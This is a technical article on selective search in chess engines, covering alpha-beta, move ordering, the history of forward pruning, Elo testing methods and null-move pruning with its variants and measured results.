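# Selective search in chess engines: null-move pruning, late move reductions, and what they show about predicting algorithmic progress

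## How chess engines search and how their strength is measured

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. Its two main parts are the search, which plays out possible continuations, and the evaluation function, which scores each position where the search stops, traditionally in units of a pawn's value. Neither part is much use alone, because the evaluation is a crude estimate and most positions have far too many continuations for a search to reach the end of the game. Programmers have worked on both since the 1950s. Much of the gain in strength has come from selective search, which examines some continuations less deeply than others or skips them altogether.

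Chess has a long and unusually well-measured record, which makes it attractive to people trying to predict how algorithms improve. But they disagree about how to interpret that record. Single engines have gained a lot from single methods, yet the strength of the world's best engine seems to have risen fairly smoothly. Judging between these two views of progress requires some knowledge of how engines search and what a rating point means.

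### Minimax and alpha-beta

Suppose White can play A or B. Black has two replies to each, White then has two moves, and the evaluation function scores each final position, with higher numbers better for White. One move by one player is a ply, so this tree is three plies deep. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, used a tree of this shape with these eight values at its ends, or leaves:

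| White's first move | Black's reply | Values after White's two possible second moves |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 5, 4 |
| A | A2 | 6, 1 |
| B | B1 | 9, 7 |
| B | B2 | 3, 2 |

Minimax works backwards from the leaves. White takes the larger number in each row, which gives 5, 6, 9 and 3. Black takes the smaller of the two rows after each first move, which gives 5 after A and 3 after B. So White plays A, and the position is worth 5. The 9 doesn't affect the result, because Black would answer B by choosing the row worth 3.

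Alpha-beta search arrives at the same 5 with less work. It carries two numbers down the tree: alpha, the score that the side to move can already secure elsewhere, and beta, the score to which the opponent can already hold that side. The search goes through the table from the top. After A1 White gets 5, so Black can hold move A to 5, and beta for the next row is 5. The first value in row A2 is 6. Black will now avoid A2 whatever its second value is, so the search skips that value. Stopping work at a position because its value already reaches beta is called a cutoff, or fail high. The search can't skip any values in the remaining rows in this order, so it visits seven of the eight leaves.

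Swapping the last two rows makes the search reach B2 before B1. White gets only 3 after B2 but already has 5 secured with A, so B is refuted and the search never examines the 9 or the 7. It visits five leaves and still returns 5.

No method can prove the value of this tree with fewer than five. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, derives the minimum from the two things a proof has to contain. It must show that White cannot get more than 5, which takes every White move but only one good Black reply to each (the leaves 5, 4, 3 and 2). It must also show that White can get at least 5, which takes one good White move at each turn against every Black reply (the leaves 5 and 6). The two sets share one leaf. In a uniform tree with b moves at every position and a depth of d plies, each set grows by a factor of b at every other ply only, so the best case is

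b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

leaves, where the brackets round half the depth up and down. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved the formula in 1975. For b = 2 and d = 3 it gives 4 + 2 − 1 = 5, as above.

An average chess position has about 35 moves, so a plain minimax search of eight plies would evaluate 35^8 leaves, or about 2.25 trillion. In the best case, alpha-beta evaluates about 3 million, only twice as many as minimax evaluates at four plies. Alpha-beta can therefore double the depth of a search for roughly the same effort.

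### Why move ordering matters so much

The formula describes the best case. In the worst case, alpha-beta saves nothing and visits all b^d leaves. How much it saves depends on the order in which it tries the moves. If the first move it tries at a position produces a cutoff, it can skip the other 34. An engine can't always identify the best move before searching, so programmers rely on guesses to order the moves.

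Some of the guesses are simple. Engines try captures early, starting with those that take the most valuable piece, because a capture often refutes a bad move. The killer heuristic tries moves that have just caused cutoffs elsewhere at the same depth. The history heuristic counts how often each move has proved best or caused a cutoff anywhere in the tree.

The most useful guess at the best move comes from the engine's own earlier searches. In iterative deepening, the engine searches to one ply, then two, then three, until its time runs out. Each round takes so much more work than the one before that the early rounds add little to the total, about 5% on average in Marsland's tests. The engine keeps its results in a transposition table, a large store of positions with their scores, the depth of the search behind each score and the best move found. If the same position turns up again through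 a different order of moves, the engine may be able to use the stored result without searching again. If the stored search was too shallow for that, the engine still tries the stored move first.

In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) tested three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello, on 20 positions each. They measured how often the first move tried caused the cutoff at positions where one occurred. When the search below was deep, it did so more than 90 to 95% of the time. Near the leaves, where most positions in a tree are and the transposition table doesn't help, the figure fell to roughly 90% (75% for the Othello program). In earlier reports they collected, chess programs' search trees were 1.2 to 2.2 times the theoretical minimum size.

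Their paper also notes that the usual minimum assumes the search sticks with the first cutoff move it finds, when another move might produce the same cutoff from a much smaller subtree. The true minimum is therefore lower, though nobody can calculate by how much for a search of any useful depth, so programs in 1994 still had some room to improve. But programs within a factor of about two of the usual minimum could not expect to search much deeper through better move ordering alone, because each further ply multiplies the work several times over.

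Good ordering also makes minimal-window search worthwhile. Once the engine has a good first move, it only has to check whether any other move is better, without finding each one's exact value. In the table's original order, A is worth 5, so the search checks whether B beats 5. The first value in row B1 is 9, which shows that B1 does not refute B, so the search skips the 7. Row B2 then shows that B does not beat 5, and the search ends after six leaves, where ordinary alpha-beta took seven. If a later move is better, the engine has to search it again to find its exact value, so the method depends on this being rare. Plaat reports that it cuts the number of leaves by around 20% in tournament programs.

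### Where the search stops

A search that stops at a fixed depth can stop in the middle of an exchange, such as after White's queen has taken a pawn but before Black takes the queen. The evaluation function would then count White as a pawn ahead. To prevent this, engines run a quiescence search at the end of each line, which continues examining captures, and sometimes checks and promotions, until the position is quiet enough to evaluate without searching further. Marsland complained that no theory existed for choosing which moves to include in this search.

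Quiescence search reduces a related fault, the horizon effect, but does not eliminate it. An engine that cannot avoid a loss may find delaying moves that push the loss beyond its maximum search depth, so the search does not count it. In an example that Marsland takes from Hermann Kaindl, a White bishop attacks a Black queen that has no escape. Black can push a pawn into the bishop's path, the bishop takes it, and Black can then push another. After eight plies Black has lost four pawns but still has the queen, so a search to that depth counts only the pawns as lost, even though Black will lose the queen as well.

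### Savings that can change the answer

Alpha-beta skips a branch only after proving that the branch cannot affect the result. Iterative deepening and minimal windows do not change the result either. The transposition table can change it slightly, for instance when two positions collide in one entry, but it does not rely on guesses about chess to save work. An engine that uses all of these techniques and no others performs a full-width, or brute-force, search, which accounts for every legal move down to a set depth.

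Forward pruning discards a branch on a guess, without proof, that the branch does not matter, and the guess can be wrong. With a reduction, the engine still searches a doubtful move, but to less than the normal depth, and can search it again more deeply if the shallow result is surprisingly good. Extensions search forcing moves, such as checks, more deeply than other moves.

In 1986 Marsland judged the forward pruning methods then in use generally unreliable and advised programmers to avoid them. He also saw why they would keep trying, because the best-case formula sets the minimum amount of search for any method that proves its answer, and only a method that gives up the proof can search less. Regan makes a similar point in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, arguing that once an engine has gained what it can from cutoffs and tables, further progress requires some compromise on soundness.

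An engine's effective branching factor is the factor by which the number of positions it searches grows with each extra ply. Regan notes two ways to compute it, either as the number of positions searched in one round of iterative deepening divided by the number in the round before, or as the d-th root of the number searched to depth d. For perfectly ordered alpha-beta, the long-run value is the square root of b, which is 5.9 for 35 moves. But the growth is uneven. By the formula, the number of positions grows by a factor of 1.9 from seven plies to eight and by a factor of 18 from eight to nine, so the ratio from a single pair of rounds can be far from the long-run value.

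Regan estimates that chess engines have an effective branching factor of about 6 with optimal cutoffs alone, and that late move reductions, which search moves far down the ordered list less deeply, can bring it below 2. The FAQ for Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, gives a factor of about 1.5 for version 15.1 at high depths, calculated as the nth root of the number of positions searched to depth n. Over 50 plies, a factor of 1.5 gives about 640 million positions, while a factor of 6 gives a 39-digit number.

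In that fifty-ply search, however, most branches end long before the stated depth and many others run past it. According to the FAQ, Stockfish can overlook a short forced mate that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth. A smaller branching factor therefore shows that an engine searches less of the tree, but only playing games can show whether it leaves out the right parts.

### Elo ratings and the two kinds of test

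Arpad Elo designed his rating system for human players, and computer chess took it over. A player rated R who meets an opponent rated R′ has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400)),

counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Equal ratings give 50%. An advantage of 10 points gives 51.4%, 100 points about 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. After each event the system raises the ratings of players who scored more than expected and lowers the others. Testers also run the formula backwards, turning a match score into a rating difference.

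Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 to every rating in a pool would leave every prediction unchanged. Someone therefore has to fix the scale by assigning a value to at least one player. Rating lists for engines do this for a chosen group of programs, which play thousands of games under fixed conditions. On Stefan Pohl's list, a Stockfish version from January 2025 is rated 3852, plus or minus 4, after 16,000 games in which it scored 69.3% against opponents with an average rating of 3705. Magnus Carlsen's rating against humans peaked at 2882, but it can't be compared with Stockfish's because the two ratings come from pools that do not play each other.

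Ratings depend on test conditions nearly as much as on the pool. Engines of similar strength now draw almost all their games from balanced openings, and draws reduce the rating differences between them. The Stockfish FAQ describes a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scored 58.5%, which implies a difference of about 60 points. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would imply 390. Testers therefore often start games from positions that favour one side, which produces more decisive results and larger rating differences. Thinking time also affects ratings. Pohl measured a gain of 20 points after giving 30% more time to one engine, Torch 3.

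A developer can measure the effect of a change by playing the new version against the old one, which is a self-play test, or by playing each version against a fixed set of other engines, which is a gauntlet. Developers commonly find that self-play gives the larger estimate of the improvement. A participant in *Issue with self play testing*, a forum discussion started by CRoberson, gives the most likely reason. If a change repairs a blind spot, the old version still has that blind spot and is weakened by it in every game, while other engines may never have had it.

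The rule has exceptions. CRoberson added knowledge of a type of king attack to the engine Ares and measured a gain of 28 points in self-play. CRoberson suspected that the true gain was higher, because the old version never launched such attacks and so never tested the new version's defence against them. In the same discussion, the developer of another engine, Andscacs, who had been testing every change against both the previous version and Stockfish, reported that a change was often good against one and bad against the other. In the forum thread *On engine testing again!*, the developer zamar observed that such conflicts were quite common for changes to the shape of the search tree, which include every pruning or reduction method, and rare for changes to the evaluation. All these reports come from developers' experience, not controlled measurement.

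Developers still use self-play because an exaggerated difference is easier to detect and because self-play needs fewer games. Comparing two gauntlet results widens the margin of error by a factor of √2, so each version would need a gauntlet of 2,000 games to match the precision of a direct match of 1,000. Don Dailey, a developer of the engine Komodo, argued in the thread *obvious/easy move* that the exaggeration does no harm if the only decision is whether to keep a change. Fishtest, the volunteer network that tests proposed changes to Stockfish, uses self-play. A contributor to the thread *Self testing vs Gauntlets* sensibly suggests using self-play to decide whether a feature helps and a gauntlet of 10 to 15 varied engines to estimate by how much. A history of progress needs the size of each gain, and a gain measured by self-play is probably an overestimate.

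### Two senses of "step change"

A step change within one engine happens when its author adds a method and the new version beats the old by a wide margin. Evidence for a step change comes from a match between the two versions or from a removal test, which switches off one feature of a finished engine and measures the Elo lost.

A step change at the frontier is a jump in the strength of the best engine at a given date, beyond the earlier trend. The natural way to measure it is in years of progress at the earlier rate. In a hypothetical case where the top rating had been rising by 50 points a year and then rose by 150 in a single year, the extra 100 points would be a discontinuity of two years.

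An engine can improve greatly without raising the top rating, as happens when the author of a weak program adopts a method the leading engines have used for years. Even in the leading engine, a method may be crude at first and need a decade of tuning to reach its full benefit, so the top rating climbs steadily without a large jump in any one year. The top rating can also jump without any new search method if a strong team enters with a much faster computer.

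## Plausible-move selection and its defeat by full-width search, 1950s to 1980s

In a 1950 paper that became the basis for most early chess programs, Claude Shannon described two ways to search. A Type A program runs a full-width search to a fixed depth. A Type B program picks a few plausible moves in each position and searches only those. Until the mid-1970s most programmers preferred Type B. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008), in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, describe Type B programs as attempts to search the way humans think, using a great deal of chess knowledge at every position to decide which moves to search.

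Searching only plausible moves seemed to save an enormous amount of work. Alex Bernstein's program, which ran on an IBM computer in the late 1950s, kept seven moves per position. A four-ply search therefore ended in 2,401 positions, compared with about 1.5 million for a full search, assuming 35 legal moves per position. Discarding the other positions also seemed to lose little. In *B\* Probability Based Search*, Berliner and McConnell (1994) estimate that no good player would consider more than 99% of the positions in a brute-force search.

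Mac Hack Six, which Richard Greenblatt and two colleagues at MIT described in 1967, was the most successful of the early Type B programs. Its plausible-move generator ranked the legal moves and passed only the best N to the search, and N usually shrank with distance from the current position. The program also had a transposition table and a better evaluation function than its predecessors. In *Computer Chess and Search* (1991), Marsland rates it above every earlier program and above most casual players. Marsland and Björnsson write in *Variable Depth Search* that it led the field for about five years.

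### Full-width search catches up

Jim Gillogly's TECH and the CHESS 4.x series, by David Slate and Larry Atkin, ended the dominance of plausible-move generators by using full-width search. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu write that plausible-move programs frequently lost to full-width programs as soon as the latter could search five plies or more. The losses were tactical, since the selective programs missed short sequences that won material or forced mate.

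Five plies had come within reach partly because computers were faster and partly because alpha-beta had removed so much of the work. The formulas from the previous section give the number of final positions in a five-ply search:

| Method | All 35 moves | 7 moves per position |
|---|---|---|
| Plain minimax | 52,521,875 | 16,807 |
| Alpha-beta, best case | 44,099 | 391 |

With good move ordering, a full-width program could consider every legal move using less than three times the computation of a minimax search limited to seven moves per position. Programs could now get much of the saving that had once required guessing which moves were worth searching.

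A selective program can also use alpha-beta, and in theory it can then search twice as deep as a full-width program. With seven moves per position, a perfectly ordered search of ten plies ends in 33,613 positions, fewer than the full-width search needs for five. Selection used up some of that advantage, since applying chess knowledge at every position takes time. Extra depth should still have helped the selective programs find tactics only a few plies deep, but they kept losing to such tactics because the right move was often missing from the tree.

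Tournament results suggest that the shift from selective to full-width search took most of the 1970s. At the first World Computer Chess Championship, in 1974, the selective program Chaos beat the favourite, Chess 4.0, but lost to the Soviet program Kaissa, which took the title. Chess 4.6 won the second championship in 1977, after more development and a move to a faster computer. In 1980 Chaos was one of the few selective programs left, but it still tied for first place with Belle, a machine by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon with special hardware for tracking and evaluating the position. Belle won the playoff convincingly.

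Marsland considered that playoff perhaps the best evidence to date that a deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. One playoff is thin evidence about the methods, especially since Belle had purpose-built hardware. Still, the two methods do not benefit equally from speed. Extra speed lets a full-width program search another ply without skipping any moves, though its evaluation function can still misjudge positions. A Type B program can use the speed to follow its chosen moves further, but it still does not examine the moves it discarded.

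### How a selective program loses the key move

Slate and Atkin, whom Marsland quotes, thought the main design problem in selective search was that the program might exclude a key move close to the root, the position in which it has to choose. A simple calculation shows how quickly the danger grows. Suppose that the best line of play is n plies long and that, at each ply, the selector wrongly drops the key move with probability p. The program sees the whole line only if every one of the n decisions is right, which happens with probability

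(1 − p)^n.

A selector that drops the key move in 5% of decisions (p = 5%) keeps an eight-ply line (n = 8) with probability 0.95^8, or about 66%. Over ten plies, the probability falls to about 60%. To keep an eight-ply line 95% of the time, the selector could drop the key move no more than about once in 156 decisions.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every ply, but real mistakes are neither. A selector that undervalues quiet sacrifices will drop them repeatedly, so its errors are concentrated in certain lines, and ordinary lines survive more often than the formula predicts. An opponent that searches every move will find the dropped lines whenever they are short enough. The formula also doesn't account for when another move is nearly as good as the lost one, in which case the mistake does little harm.

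The errors clustered because the selectors were static, judging each move before searching its consequences. A sacrifice looked like a blunder because it gives up material at once and recovers it several plies later. Marsland and Björnsson cite sacrifices that pay off in the medium term as typical of the moves early pruning missed. Berliner and McConnell found defence just as difficult, because nobody could specify what a useful defensive move looks like. A rook move may have no merit except that it prevents mate three moves later, and no static analysis detects every threat of mate in three. Plaat likewise writes that games researchers kept to full-width search for so long because harmless-looking moves can conceal deep attacks.

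### Pruning on static scores

Other early methods did not fix the number of moves in advance. They compared a move's static score, the evaluation of the position immediately after it, with the best result the search had already found. James Slagle's marginal forward pruning (1971) and Monroe Newborn's GAMMA algorithm (1975) both skipped a move if that score was worse than the best so far. The reasoning was that the opponent moves next and can be expected only to make things worse. John Birmingham and Peter Kent's razoring, from 1977, applied a version of the rule near the end of the search. (Later programmers have used the same name for rather different rules.)

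A fork shows how this goes wrong. Say White has found a move that wins a pawn, for a score of +1, and then considers a knight move that attacks both Black's queen and an undefended rook. The knight has captured nothing yet, so the static score is still 0, and the rule discards the move because 0 is below +1. But Black can save only one of the two pieces, so White wins at least a rook. Marsland notes that marginal pruning can fail in this case, when the side to move has more than one piece under attack.

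The other case he gives is zugzwang, in which every legal move is worse than passing would be. All these rules rely on the side to move being able to improve or at least maintain its position, which it can't do in zugzwang. Birmingham and Kent knew this, and defined zugzwang in their program's terms, as a state in which every available move leads to a score below the player's present bound. A quirk in the evaluation function could therefore make a position meet their definition even if no chess player would call it zugzwang.

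In 1991 Marsland repeated his earlier advice to avoid these methods and added that they had no theoretical basis. But he thought a statistically sound version might be possible, based on the probability that the remaining moves are worse than the best one found so far.

### Models of forward-pruning error

In *An Analysis of Forward Pruning*, Smith and Nau (1994) called the failure of forward pruning a major puzzle, because people seem to use some version of it and the best human players still played better than the best programs. They studied it in artificial games where every position has three moves and every game ends in a win or a loss. Their forward-pruning search drops the move that looks worst at each position and keeps the other two.

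They compared two kinds of game tree. In a P-game, each final position is a win or a loss at random, independently of the others, so knowing that one move wins is little help in judging the move beside it. In an N-game, every move adds or subtracts one point at random, and the total along the path decides the winner. Two moves from the same position share all the points scored before them, so their values tend to be close.

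For each of five tree heights, they generated 5,000 trees of each kind and measured how often the search chose a winning move over a losing one. The fair comparison is at equal effort, because pruning leaves effort for a deeper search. For example, a six-ply search of all three moves generates 1,092 positions, while a search of two moves reaches eight plies with 765. At equal effort, pruning generally did better than full search on N-games and slightly worse on P-games. When neighbouring moves have similar values, dropping the wrong one does little harm, and the extra depth outweighs the occasional mistake.

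Smith and Nau's conclusion has a second condition, that where neighbouring moves do differ greatly, the program must be able to identify the exceptions accurately. Most moves in a chess position also leave the players about where they were, but static selectors kept missing the exceptions, such as forks, sacrifices and moves that are the only defence. This seems the best explanation of why the N-game result did not carry over to the early programs, though the experiment did not test it. Smith and Nau hoped to use forward pruning in bridge, where they believed that both conditions held.

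Their comparison also favored pruning more than a tournament would have. They left out alpha-beta, which gives full-width search much of its efficiency. Their evaluation function measured the share of winning outcomes below a position, which is better information than any chess program has to guide its selection.

The P-game half of the study has a different weakness. *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* (2025) argues that trees with independent final values model real games poorly, and proposes a model in which each position's value depends on that of the position before it. But this model uses one fixed rule to generate values throughout the tree, so it doesn't distinguish sharp positions from quiet ones.

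Lim and Lee (2006), in *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search*, asked where in the tree a pruning error does the most damage. The damage depends partly on whose moves the program prunes. If it prunes only its own moves, it can underrate a line but never overrate one. If it prunes the best move, it will still choose the second-best, provided it has evaluated that one correctly. If it prunes only the opponent's moves, it may discard the reply that refutes a terrible move and then play that move.

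Lim and Lee checked this on a million random trees for each setup, with five moves per position. Wherever one of the players was to move, they dropped three moves at random. When the search pruned its own side's moves, its chance of choosing the fourth- or fifth-best move fell sharply towards zero. When it pruned the opponent's moves, the chance fell only gradually. The difference was slightly smaller in trees whose neighbouring moves had related values. A plausible-move program prunes for both sides, so at every other ply it risks the worse kind of error, which comes from pruning the opponent's moves. In a small preliminary test in chess, they also found that a program was stronger when it pruned its own moves more heavily than its opponent's.

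How much a program can safely prune also depends on depth. Minimax filters out many errors, because a wrong value changes the result only if it belongs to a move that decides the choice above it. With b moves per position, a single error at a random place has at most a 1-in-b chance of changing the value two plies higher. But searching two plies deeper multiplies the number of positions by b², so at a constant rate of pruning errors, new errors appear faster than minimax can remove them. Lim and Lee concluded that a program should prune most near the root and sharply less with each further ply.

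Mac Hack did the opposite and considered the most moves near the root, which Slate and Atkin's warning would also suggest. The two views can be reconciled, because any one error near the root is more likely to change the program's move, but there are far fewer positions there in which to make one. The practical difference may be small. In a simulation with 1,000 positions per search and a requirement that at least 75% of results be correct, pruning only at the root reached an average depth of 5.76 plies, and pruning only at the leaves reached 5.67. However, the simulated searches dropped moves at random, whereas a chess program uses at least some information about which moves are bad.

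### What remained of selectivity in the 1980s

Programmers settled on full-width search before either analysis existed, based on tournament results. The strongest machines of the 1980s, Belle, Cray Blitz, Hitech and Deep Thought, all used full-width search with some extensions for forcing moves. Cray Blitz had started out selective, using a local evaluation to discard some moves in every position. Its programmers often found that the time saved was not worth the risk, and when they got access to a Cray supercomputer they switched to full-width search and kept most of the program's chess knowledge. It won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1983. Marsland wrote in 1991 that almost every method proposed by reputable AI experts had failed at chess, and that the success of brute force remained a mystery to some of them. By then, null-move pruning, which tests a position by search before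 discarding it, was starting to bring selectivity back.

A few people had kept working on selective programs in the meantime. Awit, a Type B program from the University of Alberta, had uneven results but tied for second place at a New York tournament in 1983. Many full-width programs were also partly selective. Marsland and Björnsson describe a common design of the 1980s that searched every move for five to seven plies, then only selected moves for about as many plies again, and finished with a quiescence search. Such a program could still miss a deep idea, but it would see the short tactics that had beaten programs with plausible-move generators.

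The most ambitious alternative was Hans Berliner's B\* search, which gives each move an optimistic value as well as a realistic one. It stops when one move's realistic value is at least as good as the optimistic values of all the others, so it need not spend time on a choice that is already clear. Andrew Palay developed a version that used probability distributions and tested it on a standard book of chess tactics. Berliner and McConnell report that it came close to Belle after allowing for the difference in computing power. It solved the simple problems considerably faster but failed on some of the deep ones. A set of tactical problems is also a narrower test than a match.

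Berliner's group built Hitech to run B\*. When the machine was ready, they tried it first with ordinary alpha-beta, and it played so well that they put the original plan aside. Palay moved to another job. Berliner and McConnell later wrote that it had been foolish not to pursue both approaches in parallel.

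## Null-move pruning

Null-move pruning relies on the same assumption as the static rules of the 1970s, that the side to move can nearly always improve its position. Those rules used only the static score of the current position, whereas null-move pruning has the side to move pass and then searches to see how much harm the opponent can do with two moves in a row. Passing is illegal in chess, but the program can simulate it just by changing whose turn it is. If the passing side's score still reaches beta, some legal move would almost certainly have reached it too, so the program cuts off the search of that position without trying any.

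### The procedure

The standard version, which David-Tabibi and Netanyahu set out in full, adds a few lines to the top of the ordinary search routine:

```
search(alpha, beta, depth):
    if depth <= 0:
        return quiescence(alpha, beta)

    if not in check, and the last move was not a null move:
        make the null move
        value = -search(-beta, -beta + 1, depth - R - 1)
        take back the null move
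        if value >= beta:
            return value            (cutoff)

    search the legal moves as usual
```

The minus signs are there because one player's score is the negative of the other's. The pass uses one ply, and R reduces the depth of the following search further. The window from −beta to −beta + 1 is minimal because the search only has to establish whether passing reaches beta. If it does not, the program searches the legal moves normally. The failed test also identifies a threat, the opponent's best reply to the pass, and Marsland and Björnsson note that a program can try the moves that counter it first.

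In the previous section's example, White has found a move that wins a pawn, worth +1, and then considers a knight move. After the knight move it is Black's turn, with eight plies left to search. Beta for Black is −1, because White will not choose the knight move if Black can get −1 or better against it.

Suppose first that the knight move creates no serious threat and the static score is 0. With R = 2, Black passes and the program searches five plies (8 − 2 − 1), starting with a second White move in a row. If White can gain only 0.4 of a pawn from the extra move, Black's score is −0.4. This is above −1, so the program rejects the knight move without searching any of Black's legal replies.

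Now suppose the knight attacks Black's queen and an undefended rook. The static score is still 0, which led marginal pruning to the wrong result. When Black passes, White takes the queen. Even if Black recaptures the knight, Black has lost about six pawns' worth of material. A score of −6 is well below −1, so there is no cutoff. The program searches Black's real moves to the full depth and finds that none of them saves both pieces.

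In the first case, the five-ply search after the pass needs at least 35^3 final positions, about 43,000, whereas an ordinary eight-ply search would need at least 35^4, about 1.5 million, to show that Black can reach −1. A failed test can take as few as 35^2 positions, or 1,225, because White needs only one good move at each turn against every Black reply. Trying the test therefore adds little work even when it fails.

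### Why a search is safer than a static score

Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, explains why such a crude test works. The score after a pass is much more reliable as a lower bound on a position's value than as an estimate of it, where it is no better than any other score. When passing is good enough, several real moves usually are too, so a mistake about any one of them would not change the result. Beal calls such positions stable. Null-move cutoffs occur mostly in stable positions, so the engine searches those less deeply and keeps full depth for positions with serious threats.

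A null-move search thus identifies the exceptional positions that Smith and Nau thought forward pruning had to recognise, and it needs no chess knowledge beyond what the evaluation function contains.

Null-move pruning's mistakes also tend to be less permanent than those of a plausible-move generator. The search after a null move gets deeper each time iterative deepening adds a ply to the main search, so it may find a threat it missed in the previous iteration.

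### Zugzwang and the reduced horizon

Programs skip the null-move test when the player to move is in check, because the opponent would capture the king if that player passed. They also don't make two null moves in a row, which would return the search to the same position with less depth.

Zugzwang is a deeper problem because it contradicts the assumption behind the method. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, and Black has only a king on e8. If it is Black's turn, the only legal move is to f7, after which White's king goes to d7 and the pawn promotes. If it is White's turn, White must either give up the pawn or stalemate Black, so the game is drawn. When Black is to move, the null-move test hands the turn to White, finds the draw, and treats it as the least that Black can achieve, even though Black is lost.

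Zugzwang is rare in the middlegame but common when one or both sides have only a king and pawns. Jiang and Buro judge that the speed gained from null-move pruning far outweighs the occasional mistake, but they say that chess programs switch it off in late endgames.

The programmer Vincent Diepeveen proposed allowing two null moves in a row after all. In the example, Black passes, White passes back, and Black, who may not pass again, has to make the losing king move. In a newsgroup debate (Diepeveen and Hyatt, 1997), Diepeveen held that this made null-move search correct, though it sometimes needs a few more plies to find what a full-width search would find. Robert Hyatt, a co-author of Cray Blitz who later wrote the engine Crafty, replied that it helped in some positions and wasted time in others, and that no forward pruning method could always play correctly. The second pass also requires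 enough remaining depth, because two passes with R = 2 use up six plies.

The more common error comes from the reduced depth. Suppose four plies remain and the opponent threatens to force mate in two moves. An ordinary search would find the mate, because it covers the player's move, the opponent's first move, the reply and the mating move. A null-move search with R = 2 has only one ply (4 − 2 − 1), which covers the opponent's first move. If that move is quiet, the quiescence search that follows will probably not find the mate. The program may then cut off the search in a position it is about to lose.

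### From Kaissa to Donninger

Beal traces the null move to Kaissa, the 1974 world computer chess champion. In 1975 its developers, Georgy Adelson-Velsky, Vladimir Arlazarov and Mikhail Donskoy, mentioned that they let the program pass when it was ahead in material. A side that is well ahead does not need its best move to produce a cutoff, and because a pass is quiet, it may leave a smaller tree to search. But Kaissa searched the position after the pass to the normal depth, without the reduction that supplies most of the saving in null-move pruning.

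Others used passes to find threats. Hyatt (2000) recalled in a forum message that he did this in the 1970s. He also recalled hearing about Kaissa's method from Donskoy at the 1977 world championship in Toronto, though they didn't discuss it in much detail. By about 1981, after reading something by Beal, Hyatt was using a null move with R = 1 and allowing only one per line of play.

Beal's 1989 and 1990 articles dealt mainly with the quiescence search. Beal's program evaluated each position as if the player had passed, took the result as a lower bound, and stopped if that bound reached beta. Otherwise, it tried every move. If the evaluation only counts material, this amounts to the usual capture search, in which a player can also decline to capture.

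Beal then used that whole search as the evaluation function for a second search of the same kind. The combination picked out checks, defences and attacks on pieces without specific rules for them. After Beal added checkmate detection, the program solved 276 of 300 problems in a book of chess tactics. Belle, the champion machine of 1980, had solved 273, and Beal's program could match that score with about a fifteenth of the effort.

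Goetsch and Campbell (1990) applied the null move to general chess programs in *Experiments with the Null-Move Heuristic*. They reported that it made the search faster with only a small chance of error. Donninger (1993) described using it recursively in *Null Move and Deep Search*, and supported it with results from test positions and from tournament games against strong human players. Donninger wrote only that the data did not refute the hypothesis that the method was a serious candidate for controlling a chess program's search.

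In the recursive version, the program can pass again later in a line, provided that a real move has come in between, and the savings compound. A pass uses R + 1 plies of depth and the opponent's reply uses one more. If one side passes at every turn, the opponent gets one move for every R + 2 plies, and only the opponent's moves multiply the size of the tree. In the best case, then, each extra ply multiplies the work by

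35^(1/(R+2)).

The effective branching factor is at best 3.3 for R = 1, 2.4 for R = 2 and 2.0 for R = 3, compared with 5.9 for perfectly ordered alpha-beta. No program gets all of this saving, because passing often fails to produce a cutoff.

### Choosing R

Most early programs used R = 1, the safest setting. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu measured what that caution cost. They ran their research engine, Genesis, on 138 positions from a book of tactical exercises, after removing any in which a side had only a king and pawns. Their counts of positions searched, with the growth from nine plies to ten worked out from them, were as follows:

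| R | Searched at 9 plies | Searched at 10 plies | Growth | Solved at 9 plies | Solved at 10 plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 billion | 11.04 billion | 6.7 times | 64 | 71 |
| 2 | 0.60 billion | 1.89 billion | 3.1 times | 62 | 66 |
| 3 | 0.27 billion | 0.86 billion | 3.2 times | 53 | 65 |

At any given depth, Genesis solved the most problems with R = 1. But in a game, a program has a fixed amount of time, not a fixed depth. Searching ten plies with R = 3 took about half as much work as searching nine with R = 1, and Genesis solved 65 problems instead of 64. Ten plies with R = 2 took 15% more work than nine with R = 1, and Genesis solved 66. Differences of one or two problems mean little, but the extra work with R = 1 clearly brought no benefit.

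However, growth over a single ply can be misleading. On a larger set of 869 positions, the trees for R = 2 and R = 3 both grew by a factor of 3.2 from nine plies to ten, but from ten to eleven the R = 2 tree grew by a factor of 6.2 and the R = 3 tree by 3.1. Average growth per ply over both steps was 4.4 for R = 2 and 3.1 for R = 3.

The saving from using null-move pruning at all also increases with depth. Marsland and Björnsson tested a program for Chinese chess, a related game, on 50 positions with and without it. Without null-move pruning, the search took 1.6 times as long at five plies and 10.5 times as long at eight. At eight plies, the program solved 64% of the problems either way.

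R = 3 is fast but hard to justify near the end of a line, because with four plies left it sends the program straight into the quiescence search. Heinz (1999) therefore varied R, using 3 in the upper part of the tree and 2 in the lower part. In the engine DarkThought, this adaptive R reduced search effort by 10 to 30% at depths of 8 to 12 plies and kept the engine's tactical strength. Donninger had already suggested a variable R in 1993.

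Later programmers let R depend on more than depth. One, who signed as Tord, set R to 1 or 2 when the side to move seemed to be in danger, 3 in normal positions, and half the remaining depth (with a minimum of 4) when that side had a clear advantage and nothing exposed to attack. In such favourable positions with five plies or fewer to go, Tord skipped the search and returned the static score. Tord found that this scheme worked better than a fixed R, Heinz's scheme or verified null-move pruning.

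It is hard to say how much such refinements add. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Null Move Pruning Test Results* gives figures from Mark Lefler, who in 2007 raised R from 3 to 4 in some deeper searches by the engine Now. The new version beat the old by about 50 Elo over 100 games, but gained only about 20 over about 100 games against a variety of other programs. Gains are usually larger in self-play, but the margin of error for 100 games is around 55 points either way, so neither result proves much.

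### Verifying the cutoff

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu designed verified null-move pruning to keep the speed of R = 3 without its blunders. When a null-move search first reaches beta in a line, the program reduces the remaining depth by one ply and searches the legal moves instead of cutting off immediately. Further down that branch, it uses ordinary null-move pruning, in which a successful test produces an immediate cutoff.

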